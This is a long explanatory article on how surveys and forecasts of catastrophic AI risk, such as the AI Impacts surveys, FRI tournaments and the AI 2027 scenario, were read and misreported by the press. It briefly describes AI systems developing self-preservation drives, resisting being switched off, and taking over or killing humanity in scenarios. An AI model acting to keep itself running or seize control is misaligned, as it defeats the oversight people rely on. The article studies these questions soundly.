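The 10% claim comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts is a research project, led by Katja Grace, on how AI is likely to develop. In the summer of 2022 it emailed about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. In the questionnaire's introduction, AI Impacts acknowledged that many of the questions involved substantial uncertainties and asked people just to give their "current best guesses".

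For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The typical respondent put 5% on the worst outcome. Forty-eight percent gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

To find out what people meant by "extremely bad", AI Impacts asked some of them directly about extinction, using two wordings. One group of 149 people gave the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and their median answer was 5%. Another group of 162 gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, meaning that about half of them answered 10% or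 more.

Several well-known people then repeated the result. Tristan Harris, a campaigner on the harms of technology, wrote on his website that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI". Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wrote in TIME magazine that half of them give AI "at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction". Both left out disempowerment. Tegmark also left out the loss of control, so his sentence seems to describe the broader question, whose median answer was 5%. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the *New York Times* of "over 700 top academics", which is roughly the number who answered the whole survey. AI Impacts' list of notable citations has ten entries, five of them from the *New York Times*.

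Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, published on the Swedish news site Warp News in May 2023, called the claim a "factoid" because only 162 of the 4,271 people contacted had answered the question, "a response rate of 4 percent". Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, recommended the article the next day, according to Upcarta's page of links to it, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023).

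The 4% is also a misreading. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts showed each extinction question to a random subset of respondents. Most of the 576 people who replied but did not answer this question never saw it, so they should not be counted as refusing. Grace later reported that in the 2023 survey, which had the same design, an average of 96% of those who saw a standard question answered it. If the 2022 survey was similar, the response rate for the 10% question was close to the 17% for the whole survey.

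Asking only 162 people increases the sampling error. In a random sample of that size, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. But 48% of the 559 people who answered the question about extremely bad outcomes also gave at least 10%, so "about half" seems a fair summary of the respondents. Sundin's stronger objections are that Harris and Tegmark picked the wording with the higher median, and that people with a paper at one of two conferences are not the same as "AI researchers".

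### The middle answer, the average and the share above a line

Suppose five researchers give a probability of catastrophe, and their answers are 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16.2% because the 65% answer pulls it up. Four of the five gave less than the mean, and nobody gave an answer very near it.

A journalist could also say that 40% of these researchers give at least a 10% chance. This is a threshold statement, a summary of the form "X% of experts give at least a Y% chance". A hurried reader may remember either percentage as the probability of catastrophe, or may forget "at least" and think that two researchers said 10%, when one of them said 65%.

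A median can also be stated as a threshold in either direction. If the median is 10%, at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more, and at least half gave 10% or less. Harris could truthfully have said that half of the researchers put the risk at no more than 10%, which would have sounded like good news even though the result is the same.

### Three headlines from the 2023 survey

AI Impacts ran a larger survey in the autumn of 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted, had published in at least one of six leading conferences and journals. Nearly all of them received the question about good and bad outcomes and one of three questions about extinction.

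| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, if machines come to do every task better than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row shouldn't be higher than the second, because extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI. AI Impacts saw this pattern in 2022 and suggested that it might be noise, since different random groups had answered the two questions, or that people might find a specific story easier to believe than a general one. The gap appeared again in 2023, with more than four times as many respondents to the question about losing control. A 3.2-point difference between means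 would be unlikely to arise by chance in groups of this size, so the wording probably had an effect.

Whether researchers seem to have become less worried over time also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the share giving at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%, which would justify a headline saying that concern had fallen. But on the two extinction questions asked in both years, the medians stayed the same and the means moved by about one percentage point or less.

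Each of the headlines in the next table would be an accurate report of the 2023 answers.

| Possible headline | Figure behind it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of losing humanity's future to AI | 51.4% on the control question | The share was 38% to 49% on the others |
| Two-thirds of AI researchers think advanced AI is more likely to turn out well than badly | 68.3% on the outcomes question | Almost half of these optimists gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
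| AI researchers disagree widely on catastrophe, with a typical estimate of 5% | The median on three questions of four | The median was 10% on the fourth |

The same respondent can support both a reassuring headline and an alarming one, for example by giving 60% to good outcomes and 10% to extinction. Sixty-four percent of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Sundin made a similar point with the 2022 data, offering the mock headline "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" Sundin got the 50% by adding the means for "extremely good" (24%) and "on balance good" (26%) and counting both as paradise.

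The press mostly reported the extinction figure. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer as the researchers' shared view and left out disempowerment. Its first sentence also described AI becoming "uncontrollable", although the question about control had a median of 10%. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reported that "over 1,500" researchers put the chance at 5%. This is probably the number who gave at least 5% (57.8% of 2,704 is about 1,560), so the article seems to have treated a minimum as an estimate. Breezy Scroll made the same mistake, telling readers that 58% of scholars believe in a 5% risk.

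TIME accurately reported in one sentence that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of human extinction or "similarly severe outcomes". This made clear that 5% was a minimum and that the estimate covered more than extinction. AI Impacts did the same in its own summary and added that between a third and a half of respondents gave 10% or more. VentureBeat led instead with the forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task.

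### The aeroplane

In March 2023, Harari, Harris and the technologist Aza Raskin opened their *New York Times* essay by asking readers to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance it will crash. Like Hinton's bus, the plane example turns the number into a decision. It also represents the threshold statement correctly, since the engineers disagree and none of them has to say that the plane will crash. Most passengers would refuse to board, and they would be right not to wait for the engineers to agree on a figure. If a large share of the people who know a technology best see a serious chance of disaster, that is a good reason to examine it more closely.

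However, the engineers in the story know more than the survey's respondents, because they have drawings, test results and the records of earlier planes. Sundin objected that with AI there is no plane, or even a blueprint, and compared the survey to asking the Wright brothers in 1903 about the safety of a jumbo jet. This objection was stronger in May 2023 than it is now, because companies have since built systems much closer to the kind the survey asked about. But a researcher can publish at a machine-learning conference without having worked on the most powerful models.

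The plane story also leaves out the other half of the engineers. A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, which a passenger would surely want to know. In the story the only bad outcome is that everybody dies, while the survey question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power over their future.

The benefits differ too. A passenger who refuses to board loses a trip, but the 2022 respondents gave an average of 24% to an extremely good outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one. The choice they describe looks more like a dangerous operation that might cure the patient, and some people accept operations with a risk of death well above 10%. But patients decide for themselves, while a company that builds a dangerous AI system also exposes people who would have refused the risk. In this respect, the plane comparison is too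 mild.

### Objections to the survey, and the replies

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected AI researchers' criticisms of the 2023 survey in January 2024, soon after its results came out. Grace replied to some of them in the article and answered most of the rest in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods.

Some critics objected that AI Impacts has received funding from organizations tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has increasingly focused on catastrophic risk from AI. Grace answers that this kind of work is easy to fund, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. She adds that much of the money went to respondents, who got $50 each for taking part, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to reintroduce it. This is a fair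 reply to the charge that AI Impacts shaped its results to please funders. It doesn't quite answer the milder worry that people who already take extinction seriously will write questions about it without being paid to. Readers can check the questions, because AI Impacts publishes them.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. In the table above, the means are higher for the three extinction questions, which don't include that assumption, than for the outcomes question, which does. Respondents may have carried the assumption over from one question to the next, but it can't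 fully explain the high numbers. Grace also notes that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction.

Karger and colleagues found a more serious framing problem in research connected with a forecasting tournament. College graduates gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers react the same way, their 5% may mean little more than "small". Grace doubts this because people who mean a tiny number but feel they should type a whole one would type 0 or 1, not 5, and because researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who hadn't. She also says she knows of only one study with this result.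 These are good reasons to doubt that 5% really means one in a million, but the researchers' actual estimate could easily be 2% or 10%. Grace and colleagues write that such framing effects suggest the answers to any one question are "not an accurate guide".

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that the survey drew junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard". She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking for more work. She also criticized AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

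A survey that attracts mainly worried people can overstate how worried the wider group is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of the extinction question to survey people attending an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. Self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because the Harvard audience was a different kind of group and answered more than two years later by choosing from ranges.

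Grace's best evidence that worried researchers weren't more likely to answer the 2023 survey is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey out of fear of extinction. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. This evidence is convincing for the median but weaker for the mean and the share giving at least 10%, because a modest surplus of very worried people could raise both without changing the median.

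Such surveys may also be biased in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that they may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because it asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Grace, who ran the survey, largely concedes that the question was vague. She writes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much for disempowerment, and that the share for extinction may be low. The result is most often shortened to a "risk of extinction," which she says can mislead.

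### "Only 3%"

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of people who had posted AI papers to a preprint server between 2020 and early 2024. The survey ran in the summer of 2024, and the analysis covered 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into categories by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, or about 126 people.

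The 3.4% is the share of people who named existential risk as their greatest worry. It isn't a probability, and it doesn't show how many people worry about existential risk. Suppose every respondent thought extinction had a 10% chance but worried more about criminals misusing AI, which they considered certain. The UCL survey would then report that 0% were most worried about existential risk, while AI Impacts would report a median of 10%. The Americans in the study by Coleman and colleagues likewise gave extinction a real probability but ranked it low among their concerns.

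The question allowed researchers to name only one worry out of many, so even the most common answer came from only about one in ten. Only 4% named privacy, and only 1.3% named the environment. The 3.4% figure for extinction therefore does not show that researchers are unconcerned about it.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team divided its categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0% of answers, and "disempowerment" was another with 1.0%. AI Impacts' question covered all three. One answer could go into up to three categories, so the percentages can't simply be added, but together the three categories must cover between 4% and 8.4% of answers. These worries would still appear in only a minority of answers, though perhaps in more than worries about jobs.

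The claim got stronger as people retold it. O'Donovan and colleagues write in their summary that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise" existential risks, which is accurate. Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, wrote a popular version headlined *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* "Our survey suggests not". But the survey question asked about researchers' greatest worries, so it can't show that they are unconcerned about existential risk. Later in the article, Karanam writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. *Nature*'s daily newsletter also reported the survey in 2025. A reader who sees only "3%" beside a Gizmodo headline about a 5% chance might reasonably take both for probabilities of extinction and conclude that the experts roughly agree.

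O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the 2023 survey, by asking researchers for probabilities, treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and diverse their opinions are. The answers varied enormously, and Grace and colleagues describe the spread at length, but readers don't see it when journalists print only the median. An open question lets people say that they care more about something else, but their answers don't show how seriously they take the things they didn't mention.

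Published response rates for these surveys count different groups of people. The UCL team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 completed it. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Grace gives 4%, which counts only the 4,260 responses in the final analysis. AI Impacts' 15% for 2023 counts everyone who entered any answer, and 14% reached the last question. AI Impacts' rate was therefore about twice the UCL survey's among people who started and more than two and a half times as high among people who finished. Sundin wrongly gave 4% as the response rate of the 2022 survey, but the figure is fair for the UCL survey, which people now quote for reassurance, if only the responses in the final analysis are counted.

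A low response rate doesn't by itself make a result wrong, because the people who reply may be much like those who don't. The UCL team didn't pay respondents and expects some self-selection among them. Grace also said the choice of whom to invite wasn't transparent, but the 2026 paper explains it in detail.

### Why the researchers disagree

A median of 5% could come from a profession where everyone is mildly worried or from one split into camps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found signs of camps. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and asked the 111 who took part how far they agreed with statements about AI. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own and that we can always turn them off. People in the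 other saw it as an uncontrollable agent, and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation.

Journalists could also have drawn opposite headlines from Field's survey. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If nearly everyone responded to both statements, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can believe that the press exaggerates a risk and that engineers should still work on it.

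Many respondents did not know the ideas behind the warnings. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the argument that almost any goal gives an advanced AI system a reason to keep itself running, because it can't achieve the goal if somebody switches it off. People who knew the safety literature better were less likely to think the risks were overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

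Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but his data allow other explanations. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), and people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study. Field also had some participants read a well-known warning about AI and others an ordinary news story, and opinions barely moved in either group. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect an introduction to the argument to have a little more effect.

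Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. A survey's result will therefore depend partly on the mix of academics and company researchers it reaches. More than three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked at universities or research organizations.

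### Newer surveys

These results are already old for such a fast-changing field. The UCL answers date from the summer of 2024, and the other survey is from 2023. AI Impacts has since released its next survey, run in 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The project's website describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' 2023 survey had more respondents (2,778).

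In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said the same of faster progress. There may well have been a large swing towards caution, but some of the difference could come from the wording, because the 2023 question asked which speed would make researchers most optimistic, not which they favoured.

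## How forecasts and predicted dates were reported

Most researchers who answered the surveys gave their estimates in a few minutes. People in forecasting tournaments may spend weeks on a set of questions, read one another's reasons and be scored once the outcomes are known. Their estimates are probably more careful, but readers misunderstand them just as easily, and in one case the organizers misunderstood them too.

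### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to forecast better, ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on particular risks, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The table gives the median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction among the superforecasters and among the experts who specialized in AI.

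| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The two groups disagreed far more about the next few years than about the century. Estimates also varied hugely within each group, which the medians don't show. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero estimate for 2100, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest.

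Months of discussion did not close the gap, so FRI tried again with a smaller group of 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. People can hear the same arguments and still disagree if they start from different beliefs, such as that new technologies almost never kill everybody, or that a more intelligent species usually displaces a less intelligent one. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten thought the remaining gap was odd after "80 hours of debate", because a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann implies that rational people who share all their information should end up agreeing. The theorem, however, assumes that they start from the same prior beliefs.

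Sceptics tend to quote the tournament's superforecaster estimate of 0.38%, because superforecasters have a record of being right. People who fear AI can quote the AI experts' 3% and reply that superforecasters know less about AI and have underrated its progress, as Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Of the two figures, Growiec and Prettner's list of estimates includes only the superforecasters'. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results in July 2023, it led with extinction from any cause, for which the medians were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Quoting that 6% as the risk from AI doubles the AI experts' estimate.

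By September 2025 some of the tournament's shorter-term questions about AI had resolved. Vox covered the results in *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), and added in the headline that every one of the experts had been wrong. The headline treats the forecasts as yes-or-no predictions, since a forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance loses points when it happens but isn't proved wrong.

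### A 23% that was not a probability

No one can score a forecast of extinction, so FRI also had the tournament's participants predict one another's answers, which it could score straight away. In both groups, people who did this well tended to give lower chances of extinction. FRI used a similar method in its next large project, where it caused a mistake.

That project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which has put monthly questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* on 10 November 2025, with 339 experts on the panel. One question was about the general speed of AI progress up to 2030. Because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, FRI wrote descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. In the rapid one, AI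 outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. FRI can score these predictions by polling the panel then.

The experts predicted the share of votes each scenario would get. Their average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. In its report, FRI presented the 23% as a probability, writing that the average expert "thinks there is a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario.

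The two numbers are related, but they are equal only in special cases. Let p be the chance that an expert gives to rapid progress. Let a be the share of panelists who would pick "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and b the share who would pick it even if progress were not. The share the expert should predict, on average, is

predicted share = pa + (1 − p)b

If the panel always judged correctly, a would be 100% and b would be 0%, so the predicted share would equal p and the report's wording would be right. But experts on a panel disagree, so the predicted share can differ from p. Suppose an expert expects 90% of the panel to recognize rapid progress if it happens (a) and 20% to see it if it doesn't (b). If this expert answers 23%, their probability of rapid progress (p) is only about 4%. If a second expert expects those shares to be 60% and 5%, the same answer means that p is about 33%.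 A third expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still answer 23%, because they expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

In the election study by Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, readers who saw a candidate's chance of winning sometimes repeated it as the candidate's share of the vote. FRI made the opposite mistake, even though its researchers are professionals and had written the question themselves.

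Within days of publication, Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, raised two objections. The first was that the report should have said "best matching", because panelists had to choose one of three scenarios and could not reject them all. The second was that the answers were not probabilities. A blogger who writes as titotal took up the second objection and discussed it with FRI. By 2 December FRI had changed the report and its online announcement. In the corrected sentence, the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

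The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't change how panelists understood the question when they answered it. One superforecaster on the panel admitted answering as if the question had asked for a probability, and others probably did the same. A footnote in the original report also misdescribed the question, as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. The 23% is therefore an average of answers based on at least two readings of the question, in unknown proportions.

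FRI replied that it needs questions it can score, that it trusts the panel's judgement more than any one member's, and that each main finding of the report rests on several pieces of evidence. These are fair points, and the mistake affected one of the 18 questions. But that question was the closest to what most readers want to know, and a newspaper looking for one number from the report could easily have chosen it. The summary also gave 23% as the share of experts whose median forecast was that AI would score at least 90% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Although it described this figure as a share of experts and the other 23% as a chance, a hurried reader could easily have confused them. Copies of the uncorrected report are still online.

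### Fifty deaths or 800 million

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, conducted in the spring of 2026 on serious harm from AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. Forecasters thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes.

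The same survey asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive, or over 800 million people. Experts gave two sets of answers, depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

So the experts' figure for the smaller event by 2050 is between 12 and 62 times their figure for the larger one, and neither question was about extinction. FRI kept the two apart, and its summary of the smaller event called serious harm from AI "more likely than not" by 2050. Shortening this to "experts think an AI catastrophe is more likely than not" would make it sound like a forecast of doom, when it covers events as small as a plane crash.

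In 2022 the superforecasters' estimates were far below the experts', but here they were slightly above. The comparison is rough because the panels and years were different, but it suggests that superforecasters expect serious accidents and doubt that one would lead to human extinction. A reader who knows only the 0.38% figure might conclude that they think AI is harmless.

The press seems to have paid almost no attention to this survey, so reporters had little chance to confuse the figures. They did cover a similar study by MIT and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that 18 of the risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The headline didn't define "catastrophe", but the article explained that it could mean more than a million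 deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. This was good practice, because Hurricane Katrina alone did over $100 billion of damage in 2005, and few people would call it a step towards extinction. The definition presumably also applies to the 21.5% in Scribner's explainer, which came from the same study and can look very much like Hinton's estimate.

### A most likely year

Forecasts of when something will happen are harder still to shorten, because a careful forecaster gives every future year some probability and a headline has room for only one year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that some kind of AI arrives in 2026, 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028 and 10% for 2029, with the other 50% spread thinly over later decades. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027. The median is the end of 2029, because by then the chance has reached 50%. A reporter could honestly print either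 date, but "expected in 2027" would mislead most readers, because the forecast gives a 75% chance that the AI won't have arrived by the end of that year.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI becomes better than people at writing software in 2027 and then speeds up its own development. The story has one ending in which companies race ahead and AI kills everyone in mid-2030, and another in which people slow down and things go better.

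For the group as a whole, 2027 was the mode, or single most likely year. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do, was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that for the big questions they wrote down what they thought most likely, adding that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode". He also said they had to fill in many details that they thought were individually unlikely. For example, they gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. So the writers thought the story would almost certainly not come true in full, but that something like it might.

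Early coverage was mixed. The Star's 2025 column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* described Kokotajlo drawing the milestones on a whiteboard. It included his condition "if current trends hold", but then said the machines "will" become superhuman on schedule. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* misreported the event as well as the certainty, since nobody dies in 2027 in either ending of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are partly to blame, because they put the year in the title. In November 2025 they added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year and that their medians were later.

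### Retreats and confessions

The misreading had already caused trouble before they added the note. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and that his estimate was now around 2030 with a lot of uncertainty. Gary Marcus, a retired professor of neuroscience who has long been sceptical of claims about AI, replied with a post headlined *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, in which he wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably would not arrive this decade. That is only just true, because a median of 2030 puts the chance of AGI before then at a little under one half. Marcus had made a better argument in his first response to the scenario, that it had a very small probability of coming true exactly as described, and Lifland would agree with that.

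In December the AI Futures Project published a new model, which newspapers covered in January. The Guardian's story was headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner's reprint, under nearly the same headline, begins by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It gives 2027 as the old date for fully autonomous coding and 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. A quick reader would see a seven-year delay, although the dates are for different milestones. The article does mention that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess.

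Other outlets were less careful. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) carried the headline "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". Inc wrote in its headline that an AI expert had predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027". TechCentral.ie wrote that one outcome of the scenario was extinction by "the mid-2030s", but the date in the story is mid-2030, about five years earlier. The Independent was more careful in the body of its article, where it quoted Kokotajlo's explanation and repeated that there was a lot of uncertainty.

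Kokotajlo and Lifland answered later that month in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists three reporting errors and the outlets that made them. Some reporters implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with a new median, which makes any delay look longer. Some attributed the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, but the site showed results based on Lifland's assumptions, which give later dates. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the website. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved two to three years later, from 2028 to December 2030.

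The same post gives a history of his forecasts, which the table combines with the group's later updates. The earliest figure is reconstructed from a forecast he made on Metaculus.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | Median around 2070 |
| December 2022 | AGI | Median 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median December 2030 |
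| April 2026 | AI that replaces a company's software engineers | Median mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Between 2018 and 2022, his median date moved closer by more than 40 years, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. When it later moved further away by less than three years, the change made international news because newspapers by then had a previous date to compare it with.

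The AI Futures Project soon reversed direction again and moved the dates earlier in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which included the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) wrote that Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved towards its own more conservative dates during 2025 and then "snapped back". In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

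The large change came on 10 November 2026. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. At METR's central figure of 1.9 times the old speed, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Kokotajlo's earlier model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than the best human researchers, will likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

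Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. That condition matters because the forecasters want a pause and published the forecast partly to argue for one. But their headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omitted the condition. The words "After All" also suggest that they had once predicted 2027, dropped that date and then returned to it, which is the story they had complained about in January.

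The press reported this as another admission. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, published in Defense One and Nextgov/FCW, opened with the admission and continued, "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The "may" is accurate, but "superintelligent" usually means something well beyond the superhuman researcher that all the forecasters called likely. The headline of 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) means roughly "Former OpenAI researcher changes his story". The article was more careful than many English ones. It stated the condition about a slowdown, gave Kokotajlo's earlier odds and warned that the 80% was METR's guess. But the page's one-line summary said the forecast had moved forward by five months, when it had moved by more than a year. Five months was how far the speed-up was ahead of the 2025 scenario.

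Coverage treated Kokotajlo as retreating when he moved his date later and as having been wrong when he moved it earlier. The astronomers who tracked asteroid 2024 YR4 got similar treatment when their estimate changed, though they could point to the observations that changed it. Forecasters who publish every few months will change their dates often, and they would be worse forecasters if they didn't. But a median that moves from 2028 to 2030 and then to about 2027 within 20 months is a good reason not to plan around any one date. The most reliable part of the forecast was the wide uncertainty that the forecasters kept describing, which headlines left out.

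Others also changed their views after METR's estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a round-up of reactions, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano is describing a possibility, without giving a percentage, but people could easily repeat it as a prediction for 2027. Mowshowitz also gives a section to the many people who remain sceptical.

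### Metaculus and the market that can't pay

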